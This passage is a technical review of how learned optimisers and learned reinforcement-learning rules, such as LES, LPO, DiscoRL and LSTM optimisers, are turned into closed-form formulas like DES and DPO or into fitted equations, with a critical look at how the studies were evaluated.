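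Lange and colleagues combined the formula with the two fixed learning rates and named the result the Discovered Evolution Strategy (DES). With α_m = 1, the new mean is just the weighted average of the candidates. In the same year, Lu and colleagues also wrote a reinforcement learning rule by hand, using a formula they read off a plot of a network's output.

Anyone programming DES should use the formula above or the paper's code listing, because the pseudocode in the appendix omits the "1 −". This omission reverses the order and gives nearly all the weight to the worst candidates.

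### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses only the ranks, so it discards two of the three features that the attention layer receives. The plot can't show how much those features matter. In a large sample of Gaussian scores, a candidate's rank almost determines how many standard deviations its score is from the average, so a curve based on rank fits about as well as one based on that distance.

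Real scores are not always Gaussian. Suppose one of 256 robot controllers walks and the other 255 fall over immediately, all with the same score. The walker's score is then about 16 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 256 Gaussian scores is usually about 2.8 above it. The attention layer can respond to this difference, but the formula gives the best candidate 1.7% of the weight in both cases.

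LES varies its weights during a run. In the first 20 generations of a run on a walking robot, it sometimes gave a very high weight to the single best candidate (known as hill climbing) and sometimes spread the weight over several good ones. DES can't switch between the two, because with 256 candidates its formula never gives the best one more than about 4% of the weight, whatever the value of β. So DES must approximate LES poorly in at least some generations. Lange and colleagues call the approximation good based on the plot, but did not measure how closely the two algorithms' updates agree during training.

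### Performance on the control tasks

Lange and colleagues compared LES with DES on the same eight Brax tasks, using 256 candidates per generation for 2,000 generations. They averaged over five independent runs, with error bars of 1.96 standard errors (roughly a 95% confidence interval). With β = 12.5, DES performed similarly to LES. If this result holds up, LES's most conspicuous behaviour, switching between hill climbing and averaging, contributes little on these tasks.

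The paper shows its results as learning curves, with no table of final scores, so one can't calculate precisely how much of LES's lead DES kept. To average over tasks, the researchers also rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst result became 0 and the best became 1. The gap between two strategies therefore depends on which others were included. Suppose that LES scores 2,900 on a task and DES 2,800, and that the strategies range from 1,000 to 3,000. The rescaled scores are 0.95 and 0.90. Adding a strategy that scores −5,000 changes them to 0.99 and 0.98.

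Such averages can also hide a failure on one task when another task goes well. The appendix's separate curves for each task are more informative, but five runs per task still leave a lot of uncertainty, because reinforcement learning results often vary widely between random seeds.

### Tuning the temperature

DES did better when the researchers tuned β. In the text, they describe DES with β = 12.5 as similar to LES and tuning as a further improvement. In the figure caption, they more cautiously call DES competitive "when sufficiently tuning β". This difference matters because tuning changes what the experiment measures.

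The value β = 12.5 comes from LES, so the untuned rule tests what the researchers extracted from it. Choosing β by its results on the robots gives DES information from them that LES never had. LES had only its initial spread tuned, a setting DES also has. A tuned DES that beats LES may be a good optimiser, but its advantage does not show how well the formula captures the network.

Tuning β can also change the rule a great deal. At β = 0, all candidates get the same weight, so there is no selection. As β grows, the weight at first shifts towards the best candidates. With 16 candidates, the best one's share peaks at about 54% when β is around 4. Beyond that the weights level out, and for very large β they become nearly equal across the top half. The scheme that did badly in the ablation is therefore close to one end of the range of β, and tuning can produce anything from no selection to strong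 selection.

The researchers could use a tuned rule fairly by choosing β on some tasks and reporting results on others. Or they could give LES a matching adjustment, such as multiplying the inputs to its last softmax by a constant tuned on the same tasks. To judge DES as a new optimiser, they would compare it with hand-designed strategies that had the same amount of tuning, and would not need to include LES.

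### Deriving how the rule behaves

One advantage of a formula is that people can work out its behaviour on paper. Lange, Tian and Tang (2024), in *Evolution Transformer*, list three properties that an evolution strategy should have:

- If the scores are random, the mean should not drift.
- If someone shifts the whole problem, the search should shift with it.
- On a steady slope, the spread should grow so that the search speeds up.

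They tested for these properties by running their optimiser, a transformer with about 300,000 weights, on small problems. No runs are needed to show that DES has the first two properties exactly. If the scores are random, a candidate's rank is unrelated to its position, so the expected weighted average is the old mean. Shifting the problem shifts all candidates equally and doesn't change their ranks.

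The third property depends on the number of parameters. With one parameter and 16 candidates, the best candidates on a slope are far from the mean, and the spread grows by roughly 3% per generation. With many parameters, each one has little influence on the ranking, so the highest-weighted candidates are hardly farther from the mean than the others in any single parameter. With 16 candidates, the spread then shrinks by about 0.6% per generation, because the update contains the square root of an average over a few candidates, and the square root of a noisy quantity is too small on average.

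If all parameters contribute equally to the slope, an approximate calculation puts the break-even point at about 7 parameters for 16 candidates and about 120 for 256. With more parameters than that, the spread shrinks even on a steady slope. The robot controllers have thousands of parameters, so with 256 candidates this effect alone would roughly halve the spread over 2,000 generations.

DES thus has a slow decay schedule for the spread, though nobody wrote one into it. This may well be useful, since the researchers set a faster decay by hand for OpenES, one of the baselines, multiplying the spread by 0.999 in every generation down to a minimum. But the decay in DES also means it can't recover from an initial spread that is too small on a large problem, at least where each parameter has little effect on the score. LES uses the same equation for the spread and probably has the same tendency,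 but its varying learning rates would make the calculation harder.

### Later code and benchmarks

DES is available in at least two software libraries, *evosax* (Lange, 2022) and EvoX, a library for evolutionary computation whose version is based on the one in *evosax*. The EvoX version keeps β = 12.5 and the learning rates of 1 and 0.1 as defaults. It numbers the ranks from 0 to N − 1 and divides by N − 1, as the original paper's code listing does, which changes the weights slightly. For 16 candidates, the first six become 0.25, 0.24, 0.21, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.03. With hundreds of candidates, the difference is negligible.

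Being included in a library shows that a rule is easy to program, which is one reason to want a formula, but it is not evidence that the rule performs well. No outside group seems to have published a benchmark of DES.

*MetaBox-v2* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2025), an outside benchmark, compared LES, the teacher, with 14 other learned optimisers and 5 hand-designed ones. The learned optimisers were meta-trained on 8 ten-dimensional test functions, and all 20 optimisers were run on 16 other functions. Averaged over 51 runs per function, LES came 19th, ahead of only a method that prompts a language model for solutions. On one function, a sharp ridge, LES ended at an average of 1,099 (lower is better), compared with 191 for particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995, and 1.4 for the more recent SHADE.

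This result does not necessarily contradict the original study, because the conditions differed. Ma and colleagues allowed 20,000 evaluations per run, 25 times as many as in the original meta-training, and Lange and colleagues had warned that the learning-rate network can fail on long runs. Most of the strong competitors were variants of differential evolution, which the original study did not include. Ma and colleagues also retrained LES, on fewer functions than the ten in the largest original set. According to the documentation of MetaBox's *src.baseline.metabbo.les*, they used CMA-ES for this training, as the original study did. A gap this large could still mean that the new training went wrong.

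Adding DES to the benchmark would have helped explain LES's poor results, because DES needs no meta-training and has no learning-rate network. If DES had done well where LES did badly, one of those two would probably be the cause. If DES had also done badly, the weights or the basic design would be the more likely cause.

LES had one of the two highest robustness scores in the same benchmark. Ma and colleagues calculate this score from the change in each optimiser's performance between the training suite and other suites. The score depends only on the optimiser's own performance, so one that performs equally badly everywhere gets 1, while an excellent one that loses half its performance on new problems gets 0.61. Ma and colleagues note that LES's absolute performance was low and leave its high robustness score for later analysis.

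Larger networks trained in this way can also do badly on new kinds of problem. In 2024, Lange and colleagues first trained their transformer to imitate a hand-designed strategy, the opposite of distilling a network into a formula. They then meta-trained it on test functions, and it quickly got better on those functions but much worse at training neural networks. LES, which is about a thousand times smaller, had transferred from such functions to robots without this problem. Its attention layer may have too few weights to learn much that is specific to the test functions, which would also help explain why such a short formula could replace it.

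### A genetic algorithm with learned parts

Lange, Schaul and colleagues applied the same method to a genetic algorithm in *Discovering Attention-Based Genetic Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2023). A genetic algorithm keeps a collection of good solutions, called parents, instead of a mean and a spread. In each generation it copies some of the parents, adds random noise to the copies and chooses which of these children replace a parent. The mutation rate is the size of the noise.

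Lange and colleagues replaced two steps of a genetic algorithm with attention modules that have fewer than 1,500 weights in total. The selection module gives each parent a probability of being replaced by each child or of staying. The other module multiplies each child's mutation rate by a factor. They meta-trained both modules on ten test functions. On most test functions, the resulting algorithm beat all four tuned genetic algorithms they compared it with, and on control tasks it was competitive with them.

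Their ablation was more thorough than the one for LES because they meta-trained a separate version for each combination of learned and conventional steps, so the remaining modules could adapt to the absence of the others. Learned mutation rates were crucial for training neural networks. The researchers suggest this is because good network weights differ from each other on a small scale, so the search must be able to reduce its noise. A learned module for choosing which parents to copy made no significant difference, and one for mixing several parents worsened the results on an image classifier.

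They then put the trained modules into a conventional genetic algorithm, which kept the best solutions and used a fixed mutation rate. On four neural network training tasks, each module on its own improved the algorithm's average performance over five runs. Each module is therefore useful without the others, and someone could try to write a separate formula for each.

The transplant doesn't show that the modules are better than hand-designed ones, because a fixed mutation rate is easy to beat. Another baseline in the study uses a classic rule that doubles the rate when a fifth of the mutations help and halves it otherwise. Adding that rule to the same conventional algorithm would be the natural comparison for the learned mutation rates.

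Lange and colleagues also examined how the modules behave on a two-dimensional bowl. A good child often replaced several parents at once, which made it more likely to be copied in the next generation and less likely to disappear by chance. Mutation rates fell as the search approached the minimum, and children of poor parents tended to have higher rates. In the appendix to *Discovering Attention-Based Genetic Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, they plotted the modules' outputs against the children's scores and ranks and found roughly linear relationships, with better children having a higher chance of selection and lower mutation rates.

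Straight lines are simpler than the S-curve behind DES, and a rule based on them might need only a slope and an intercept for each module. The researchers suggest designing new genetic algorithms this way, but they went no further than the plots and acknowledge that the mechanisms are still not fully understood. The plots come from a single run on one of the easiest problems, so it is unclear whether the lines would stay straight on a network with thousands of weights.

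## Writing a closed form for a learned reinforcement learning rule

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) wrote a formula for a learned rule in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from trial and error which actions earn reward. They trained a network to compute one term of an existing algorithm's loss function, plotted the network's gradients, and used the plots to write a two-line formula that trained simulated robots about as well. An ordinary gradient method still computes the updates to the agent's parameters.

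### Ratios, advantages and clipping

An agent's policy π is usually a neural network that takes in the state s of the environment and gives a probability for each action a. The agent acts for a while and then uses the record to improve the policy. Each recorded action has an advantage A, an estimate of how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state. A good action has a positive advantage and a bad one a negative advantage. It also has a ratio,

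r = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

which compares the action's probability under the policy being adjusted with its probability under the policy that collected the data. The ratio starts at 1 and moves as the update proceeds.

Maximising the average of rA would make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. But the advantages are noisy, and they describe the old policy, so they become less reliable as the policy moves away from it. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm from 2017, therefore maximises

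min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip cuts off r at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a good action earns credit for a higher probability only until r reaches 1.2. After that the objective is flat and there is no incentive to go further. For a bad action, the objective becomes flat once r falls below 0.8. Nothing pulls the policy back after it has crossed a limit, and since all actions share the same network weights, updates meant for other actions can push a ratio well past it.

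### Which penalties are valid

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, fit PPO and several other algorithms into one template. At each update, the new policy is the one that maximises the average advantage minus a penalty for changing. They call the penalty the drift. PPO's drift for a single action is

ReLU( [r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] A )

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Subtracting this from rA gives back the clipped objective exactly.

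A valid drift function has to meet two conditions:

- It is zero when the new policy equals the old one, and never negative.
- Its gradient is zero at that point, so that very small changes cost practically nothing.

Kuba and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, any algorithm in the template never makes the policy worse, and the expected reward converges to the best possible value. The first condition prevents the policy from getting worse because keeping the old policy scores zero, so the chosen policy's advantage must be at least as large as its drift penalty. The second condition stops the algorithm from getting stuck. If the penalty were 2|r − 1|, which has a sharp corner at r = 1, raising the probability of an action with an advantage of 1 would always add twice as much penalty as advantage, and the policy would not change. If the penalty is flat at r = 1, some small step always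 raises the score when the policy can still improve.

These guarantees apply to the exact update, with correct advantages and a true maximum over policies. In practice, PPO estimates the advantages and takes a few gradient steps on a neural network. Kuba and colleagues tested the theory on three toy problems, with one random seed each, and the results agreed with it. They also argue that the theory explains why PPO works so well. They point to an early variant of PPO that performed poorly, whose penalty was invalid because its strength jumped up or down between updates. A later version with constant strength is valid and performed well.

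But the conditions also allow a drift of zero everywhere, which gives classical policy iteration, a method they say is unstable with neural networks. The guarantee is the same with a good penalty, a bad one or none, so it can't explain why one valid drift function works better than another in practice. This freedom appealed to Lu and colleagues because they could use meta-training to choose the penalty from an infinite set of valid ones.

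### The drift function as a network

Their network receives eight numbers for each action, all computed from r and A:

(1 − r), (1 − r)², (1 − r)A, (1 − r)²A
log r, (log r)², (log r)A, (log r)²A

They first rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. The network has one hidden layer of 128 tanh units and no bias terms, which comes to about 1,150 weights. Writing N for its output, the complete drift function is

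f = ReLU( N + PPO's drift − 0.000001 )

This construction meets both conditions whatever the weights are. All eight inputs are zero at r = 1, and the network has no biases, so its output N is zero there too. The outer ReLU keeps f from going negative. Subtracting a millionth keeps f at exactly zero in a small window around r = 1, so its gradient there is zero. But the window can be very narrow. If N rises with a slope of 0.1, the penalty starts when r is 0.00001 away from 1. The network can therefore learn something very close to the sharp corner that the second condition is supposed to exclude.

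Adding PPO's drift makes meta-training start close to PPO. Lu and colleagues point out that it also tests whether PPO's penalty is already the best possible, in which case the network could learn to output zero.

They meta-trained the network on a single Brax task, the four-legged Ant, using an evolution strategy. Each candidate set of weights trained a new agent for 30 million simulator steps, and its score was the reward the trained agent earned. The strategy tested perturbations in pairs with opposite signs, which reduces noise. If each candidate trained one agent, 32 candidates in each of 672 generations comes to about 21,500 agents and 645 billion simulator steps. Meta-training took two days on four GPUs. The researchers call the learned rule Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO) and note that it was still improving when they stopped.

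"Discovered Policy Optimisation" also describes LPO-Zero, a version of LPO trained without the PPO term on several Brax tasks. Training used 350 TPU workers for two days, and LPO-Zero still did much worse than LPO. The two versions also differ in network size, tasks and number of updates, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the PPO term alone.

### What the gradients looked like

LPO keeps no memory and depends only on r and A, so a single plot can show everything it does. Lu and colleagues drew a heat map with r on one axis and A on the other, where colour shows the slope of the objective, rA − f, with respect to r. The update makes the action more likely where the slope is positive and less likely where it is negative.

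For PPO, the slope equals A until r reaches the limit, and is zero beyond it. LPO's map differed from this in two main ways:

- *Rollback.* When a bad action had already lost a lot of probability, the slope became positive, so the update pushed the probability back up. This happened roughly where r was below 1 − ε, the point at which PPO merely stops pushing.
- *Cautious optimism.* When a good action had already gained probability, LPO kept pushing beyond PPO's limit, but more and more gently. It eventually stopped for the most extreme advantages, which may be errors in the estimates.

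Lu and colleagues also trained drift functions on other single tasks, and these generally looked similar. LPO-Zero learned a cut-off like PPO's, but only for bad actions.

They connect both features to exploration. An agent that keeps bad actions possible and continues to make good ones more likely should spread its probability more widely, giving its policy higher entropy. During training on Ant, entropy stayed significantly higher with LPO than with PPO, even though no reward for entropy had been added.

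LPO's map also had sharp spikes in the gradient close to r = 1, for good actions that were losing probability and bad ones that were gaining it. The spikes appeared consistently in LPO but not in LPO-Zero. Lu and colleagues tried adding them to their formula, but left them out after seeing no improvement. They guessed that the spikes come from how the network is built. Such spikes are at least possible in the narrow window around r = 1.

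### The closed form

The formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), keeps rollback and cautious optimism. It has no connection with Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models with the same initials. Its drift function is

for A ≥ 0: f = ReLU( (r − 1)A − α tanh( (r − 1)A / α ) )
for A < 0: f = ReLU( (log r)A − β tanh( (log r)A / β ) )

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. For small x, tanh x is almost equal to x, so the two terms nearly cancel and the penalty starts out flat, as the theory requires. For good actions, it grows at first with the cube of (r − 1)A.

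Take r = 1.5 and A = 1. With ε = 0.2, PPO's penalty is (1.5 − 1.2) × 1 = 0.3. DPO's is 0.5 − 2 tanh(0.25) = 0.5 − 0.4898, or about 0.01. The slopes differ even more. PPO has stopped pushing, while DPO still pushes the probability up at 94% of full strength. Lu and colleagues don't give the ε they used, but with ε = 0.3 PPO's penalty would still be 0.2 and its slope zero. Other combinations, again with ε = 0.2, bring out the rest of the formula's behaviour:

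| Ratio r | Advantage A | PPO's penalty | DPO's penalty | PPO's slope | DPO's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.40 | 2.07 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.34 |

The first three rows show both caution and optimism. An advantage of 8 gets a weaker push than an advantage of 1, although at r = 1 its push would be eight times as strong. LPO's curves for different advantages cross in the same way, and Lu and colleagues mention that the formula reproduces this crossing.

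The last two rows show the rollback. The formula still pushes a bad action down at r = 0.7, but pushes it back up at r = 0.5. For A = −1, the change comes at about r = 0.56, well below the 1 − ε at which Lu and colleagues locate LPO's rollback. The change comes at r = 0.8 only when the advantage is about −3.9, which is rare after rescaling. So either "roughly 1 − ε" describes mainly the outer part of the heat map, or the formula's rollback starts later than the network's. The paper compares the two maps by eye and gives no numerical measure of fidelity that would settle this.

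The same calculation complicates the explanation for the higher entropy. For ordinary bad actions, DPO keeps reducing the probability after PPO has stopped. The ratio also returns to 1 after each update, so an action that keeps an advantage of −1 could lose 44% of its probability with every update, leaving 0.3% of the original after ten. Rollback limits how far a single update can go, but it doesn't stop a consistently bad action from soon becoming rare. Perhaps the restoring push matters mostly when PPO would overshoot its limit, or cautious optimism accounts for more of the entropy. Lu and colleagues state that the two features contribute most to LPO's performance, but their published ablation varies the network's inputs, and they report no test of DPO with only one of the features.

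### How well the formula trained agents

Lu and colleagues ran PPO, LPO and DPO on a set of Brax tasks with ten random seeds each. They report that DPO matched LPO and that both beat PPO. They say this of the evaluated environments in general in the text, but only of "most environments" in the figure caption. LPO and DPO also varied less from run to run than PPO.

Ant was the only Brax task used in LPO's meta-training, so the other Brax tasks are out-of-distribution tests for the network. They are fairly mild tests, because they use the same simulator, though the robots and settings such as training length differ. A harder test used MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games, again with ten seeds. The paper presents the MinAtar curves as evidence of out-of-distribution performance, but its text does not rank the three algorithms on them.

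All the results are learning curves with error bars of one standard error. These bars are about half as wide as the 95% intervals that Lange and colleagues used, so gaps look clearer. As with the discovered evolution strategy, there is no table of final scores from which to calculate the share of the lead that the formula keeps. If DPO matches LPO, that share is close to 100% wherever LPO has a clear lead.

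The comparison with PPO is stricter than in many studies of learned optimisers. On Brax, Lu and colleagues kept the settings that others had chosen for PPO, and improved the baseline by rescaling its advantages. On MinAtar, they tuned PPO and used its settings unchanged for the other two algorithms. They did not include a version of PPO with a higher limit on the ratio for good actions only. Since DPO hardly penalises a ratio of 1.5 for a good action, this simple change might close some of the gap between PPO and DPO.

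On Ant, entropy stayed higher with both DPO and LPO than with PPO, which is better evidence that DPO is a good copy of LPO than reward alone. However, the researchers judged at least one possible addition, the spikes, by its effect on performance, and they don't explain how they chose α and β. If they chose these constants on the same tasks they report, DPO has the same unfair advantage as the discovered evolution strategy with a tuned temperature, and its performance is weaker evidence about LPO.

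Researchers had already proposed rollback as an improvement to PPO by 2020, and Lu and colleagues cite that work. Meta-training therefore partly reproduced a known idea, as it did with the graded weights in the discovered evolution strategy. The new part was applying rollback to bad actions and a soft limit to good ones, whereas PPO treats the two cases alike.

### Why this network was easy to read

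LPO has more than twice as many weights as the learned evolution strategy of Lange and colleagues, but its behaviour can be shown in a single plot, mainly because it has two inputs and no memory. Lu and colleagues chose this design deliberately. They decided against adding information such as the progress of training, partly because more inputs would have made the result harder to analyse.

The theory contributed less directly, through a template that confines the learned part to one well-understood place in the algorithm. The network can only learn a penalty for changing the policy, so a reader knows what each value means. The theory's conditions fix the penalty's value and slope at r = 1 but barely constrain its shape elsewhere. They also made the formula easy to check, since half a page of calculus is enough to confirm that DPO meets them.

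Starting from PPO gave Lu and colleagues a familiar map for comparison, so they could concentrate on the differences. They could have read the network without this starting point, because the map of LPO-Zero was just as easy to draw and also showed a recognisable feature. The PPO start probably mattered more for performance, since LPO-Zero did so much worse that a formula for it would have had little practical value. Starting from PPO may have made the map slightly harder to read, if it is connected with the spikes.

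Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, show that limiting the network to two pieces of information reduces its performance. They gave the same kind of network a third, the fraction of training completed, by adding a copy of the eight inputs multiplied by that fraction. This preserves the theoretical guarantees. They meta-trained the network on one MinAtar game, Space Invaders, and tested it on other MinAtar games and on Brax. It did significantly better than LPO and PPO on a wide range of tasks, though with only three seeds, and often overtook PPO only towards the end of training.

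At the start of training, its heat map closely resembled the original LPO's, with rollback for bad actions and no clipping for good ones. The same two features therefore appeared in a network trained on an arcade game instead of a robot, although some of the same researchers did both studies. By the end of training, the map had reversed, with rollback for good actions and no limit on how much probability bad ones could lose. The average slope had also changed from positive to negative, which discourages exploration.

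DPO can't express such a reversal, because its penalty depends only on r and A. Its two fixed constants seem to describe roughly how the more capable network behaves early in training. A time-dependent formula could, for example, gradually replace DPO with its mirror image, but Jackson and colleagues gave only plots of the beginning, middle and end of training. They also did not include DPO in their comparison. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) later tried distilling LPO automatically instead of reading plots.

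### DiscoRL, a rule without a formula

Google DeepMind's Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) gave their network far more freedom in DiscoRL, a rule published in *Nature*. The network defines the whole loss for the agent's policy and for a set of extra predictions the agent makes, rather than adjusting one penalty inside a known algorithm. No one seems to have written the rule as a formula.

A person decides what an ordinary agent should predict, such as how much reward will follow an action. A DiscoRL agent also outputs a list of 600 numbers with no preset meaning, and meta-training determines what they should predict and how the policy should use them. A formula for DiscoRL would have to account for these numbers as well as the update.

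Oh and colleagues meta-trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and a larger one, Disco103, on those games and two other collections of environments. Both trained agents on games outside the meta-training set, including NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and it improved as the researchers added environments. Meta-training Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours, compared with roughly 190 GPU-hours for LPO.

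Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions carried information about important events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the agent's own policy. They also studied how the rule uses bootstrapping, which means training a prediction on the agent's own later predictions. Like Maheswaranathan and colleagues, they identified mechanisms but did not assemble them into a rule that could replace the network. A programmer could know that a prediction carries information about future rewards and still not know how to compute its target.

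Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, still calls the update machinery of Disco103 an "uninspected black box". Luo studies a part that LPO doesn't have, a recurrent memory of 128 units that persists across updates throughout an agent's training. Luo changed this memory without changing the rule's weights, which is closer to an ablation than the earlier analysis of predictions.

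Luo multiplied all rewards in Catch, a small game in which the player catches a falling ball, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. With its memory working, Disco103 learned the game well at every factor. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule learned well only at factors of 1 or more. The memory therefore helps the rule cope with small rewards.

A transplant experiment suggests that the memory stores something about the size of rewards, though it may also store other things. Luo copied the memory from one training run into a new run with rewards multiplied by 0.001, and held it fixed there. The new agent scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect play, when the memory came from a run with the same reward scale, but only 0.02 when it came from a run with rewards multiplied by 1,000. Letting the memory change after the transplant raised this score to 0.53.

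LPO and DPO can handle different reward scales largely because a line of ordinary code rescales the advantages in each batch. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 therefore leaves the inputs to the drift function the same, as long as the advantage estimates grow in proportion. A formula for DiscoRL might likewise replace part of the memory with an explicit running estimate of reward size.

A closed form might replace some of the memory with constants. On a larger version of Catch, Disco103 scored 0.97 with its memory working normally and 0.79 when Luo kept the memory at zero. Freezing the memory after 400 updates gave 0.95, so most of the benefit came from information that the rule had stored by then. But the frozen values came from the agent's own run, so a formula would need some way to calculate them.

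Luo's experiments used small games, and the memory mattered more in some than in others. In a simplified version of Breakout, the rule handled all five tested reward scales with or without the memory. In full Atari Pong, none of Luo's 30 runs learned to play, so Luo had no competent agent on which to test the memory.

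## Fitting an equation to the optimiser automatically

Lu and colleagues could read a formula off a heat map because their network had only two inputs. An LSTM optimiser responds to a long history of gradients, which no single plot can show, so Zheng and colleagues used a search program to find an equation. The equations fit some optimisers closely and others poorly, and they fit best where a person had already built much of Adam's formula into the optimiser's inputs.

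### Symbolic regression

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of an equation, such as y = ax + b, and the computer finds the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. Most programs do this by imitating evolution. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes one such program, PySR, which stores each equation as a tree of operators, variables and constants. The tree for −0.01 × g has three nodes: the multiplication, the constant and the variable.

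PySR starts with small random equations and repeats these steps:

- Draw a few equations at random and pick the one that fits the data best, or occasionally a worse one.
- Copy it and change the copy, for example by replacing an operator or adding a branch. Sometimes two equations exchange branches instead.
- Put the new equation in the place of the oldest one.
- Every so often, simplify the equations algebraically and tune their constants with a conventional optimiser.

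Longer equations can usually fit better, so the program returns the most accurate equation it has found at each level of complexity, and the user picks one. By default, complexity is the number of nodes in the equation's expression tree. The search may miss the best equation, and the probability of this is generally unknown, according to *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022).

### From a trained LSTM to an equation

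Zheng and colleagues applied this kind of search to inputs and updates recorded from trained optimisers. The search used 5,000 examples, a population of 200 equations and 300 iterations, and took about five hours on an ordinary processor.

The researchers fixed the building blocks in advance: the four arithmetic operations, squares, roots, powers, exponentials and several functions that appear in neural networks or limit large values, such as tanh and ReLU. They redefined roots and powers for negative numbers, so that the square root of −4 is −2. The variables are the 20 most recent gradients, rescaled to a variance of 1. If the teacher receives other quantities instead, those are the variables.

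Other researchers had searched for update rules directly, which requires training a network with every candidate to score it. Zheng and colleagues instead score each candidate by how well it matches the recorded updates, which takes much less computation. They then choose an equation from the resulting list based on its accuracy and complexity. As an optional last step, they make the coefficients trainable and meta-train them on a new problem.

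An equation with a 20-step window can't fully reproduce some behaviour. For example, momentum with β = 0.9 gives 12% of its total weight to gradients more than 20 steps old. The MNIST optimiser of Maheswaranathan and colleagues could keep a separate learning rate for each parameter until gradients changed it. The equation can't do this unless the rate can be worked out from recent gradients.

### Reading one equation

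One of the teachers was an LSTM of the kind designed by Andrychowicz and colleagues, meta-trained on small convolutional networks that classify MNIST digits. The search produced this rule, where t is the step number and i runs from 0 to 19:

Δθ = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh t) × [ erfc( sinh(gₜ) + Σ cᵢ tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ) ) − 1 ]

The part before the square bracket is a shrinking step size. For all but the smallest t, asinh t is close to ln 2t, so the step size falls roughly as (2t)^−0.835. If t counts steps directly, the step size starts at 0.013 and reaches 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100. The LSTM doesn't receive the step number, but it may keep count in its state, as the optimisers of Maheswaranathan and colleagues seemed to do. Or its updates may have shrunk for some other reason during the recorded runs, with t standing in for that reason.

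The bracket sets the step's direction and limits its length. The function erfc(u) − 1 is an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to −1, so a positive gradient moves the parameter down, and no step can be longer than the step size. With all the cᵢ at zero, a gradient of 0.1 produces a step 11% of the maximum length, a gradient of 1 produces 90%, and a gradient of 3 produces almost 100%.

When g is small, the sinh(g) and tanh(g) inside erfc are both almost equal to g, so for small gradients the whole equation is momentum with a separate weight for each of the last 20 gradients. The two functions differ when g is large. For example, sinh(3) is about 10, but tanh(3) is just under 1. A large new gradient can therefore outweigh the older ones, each of which contributes at most its cᵢ, however large it was.

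Zheng and colleagues identify momentum, a decaying step size and clipping in this equation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found the same mechanisms by other means, which makes this interpretation more plausible. But the paper omits the values of the weights cᵢ, so readers can't run the equation or check whether the weights decrease with age as they do in momentum. It also doesn't report how well this equation fits the LSTM.

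### Recovering known optimisers

For other equations, the researchers report R², the usual measure of fit:

R² = 1 − Σ (u − û)² / Σ (u − ū)²

Here u is the teacher's update, û the equation's prediction and ū the teacher's average update. A perfect equation has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average has an R² of 0. Errors can be sizeable even when R² is high. An R² of 0.89 leaves 11% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is the square root of 0.11, or 33% of the typical variation in the updates.

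Zheng and colleagues checked the method by applying the search to formulas they already knew. They took the gradients from training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, on the small images in CIFAR-10.

| Known formula | What the search found | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, −0.01gₜ | The same formula | 1.0 |
| Momentum with β = 0.6 | Weights of 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, then a small asinh term | 0.97 |
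| Eleven weights falling evenly from 1 to 0 | Nine weights, most of them within 0.06 of the true ones | 0.94 |
| gₜ² + gₜ₋₁ + 2gₜ₋₂ + e^gₜ₋₄ | 0.997gₜ² + 2 tanh(0.47gₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₂ − 0.101gₜ₋₉) + 1.0007 + gₜ₋₄ | 0.98 |
| Adam with β = 0.9 | A weighted sum divided by the root of a sum of squares, with extra asinh terms | 0.89 |

The momentum weights are very close to the true ones (1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13). For Adam, the search found the right general structure but added asinh terms that Adam doesn't have. Anyone who knows Adam can dismiss these terms as noise, as Zheng and colleagues do. But if an equation for an unknown optimiser had the same R² and included an asinh term, that term would look like a form of clipping that the network had learned.

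A clear example is the fourth formula, where the search put two terms inside a tanh although the true formula has no clipping. The search can therefore produce tanh functions even when there is no LSTM. Those in Zheng and colleagues' equations for LSTMs may still reflect the tanh functions inside an LSTM, as they suggest.

A second check, in the appendix, went much worse. The researchers fitted equations to momentum and Adam on two simpler problems, a ten-dimensional test function and a small MNIST classifier. R² was 0.83 and 0.85 for momentum but only 0.25 and 0.31 for Adam. They nevertheless describe these scores as high and the fits as reliable.

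On the same two problems, equations for LSTMs that receive raw gradients had an R² of 0.46 and 0.54. For LSTMs that receive Adam-style inputs, R² was 0.93 or 0.94. These LSTMs were easier to fit with an equation than Adam, even though Adam is only a few lines long, probably because they receive averages that ordinary code has already divided by √v, so the search doesn't have to find that step. A high R² for these LSTMs is therefore weak evidence that the search could recover a complicated rule from raw gradients.

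R² also gives the most weight to large updates. If a teacher's step size shrinks as in the equation above, an update at step 100 is about 80 times smaller than one at the start and gets about 7,000 times less weight. An equation could then have a high R² and still be badly wrong late in training.

### Running the equations in the teacher's place

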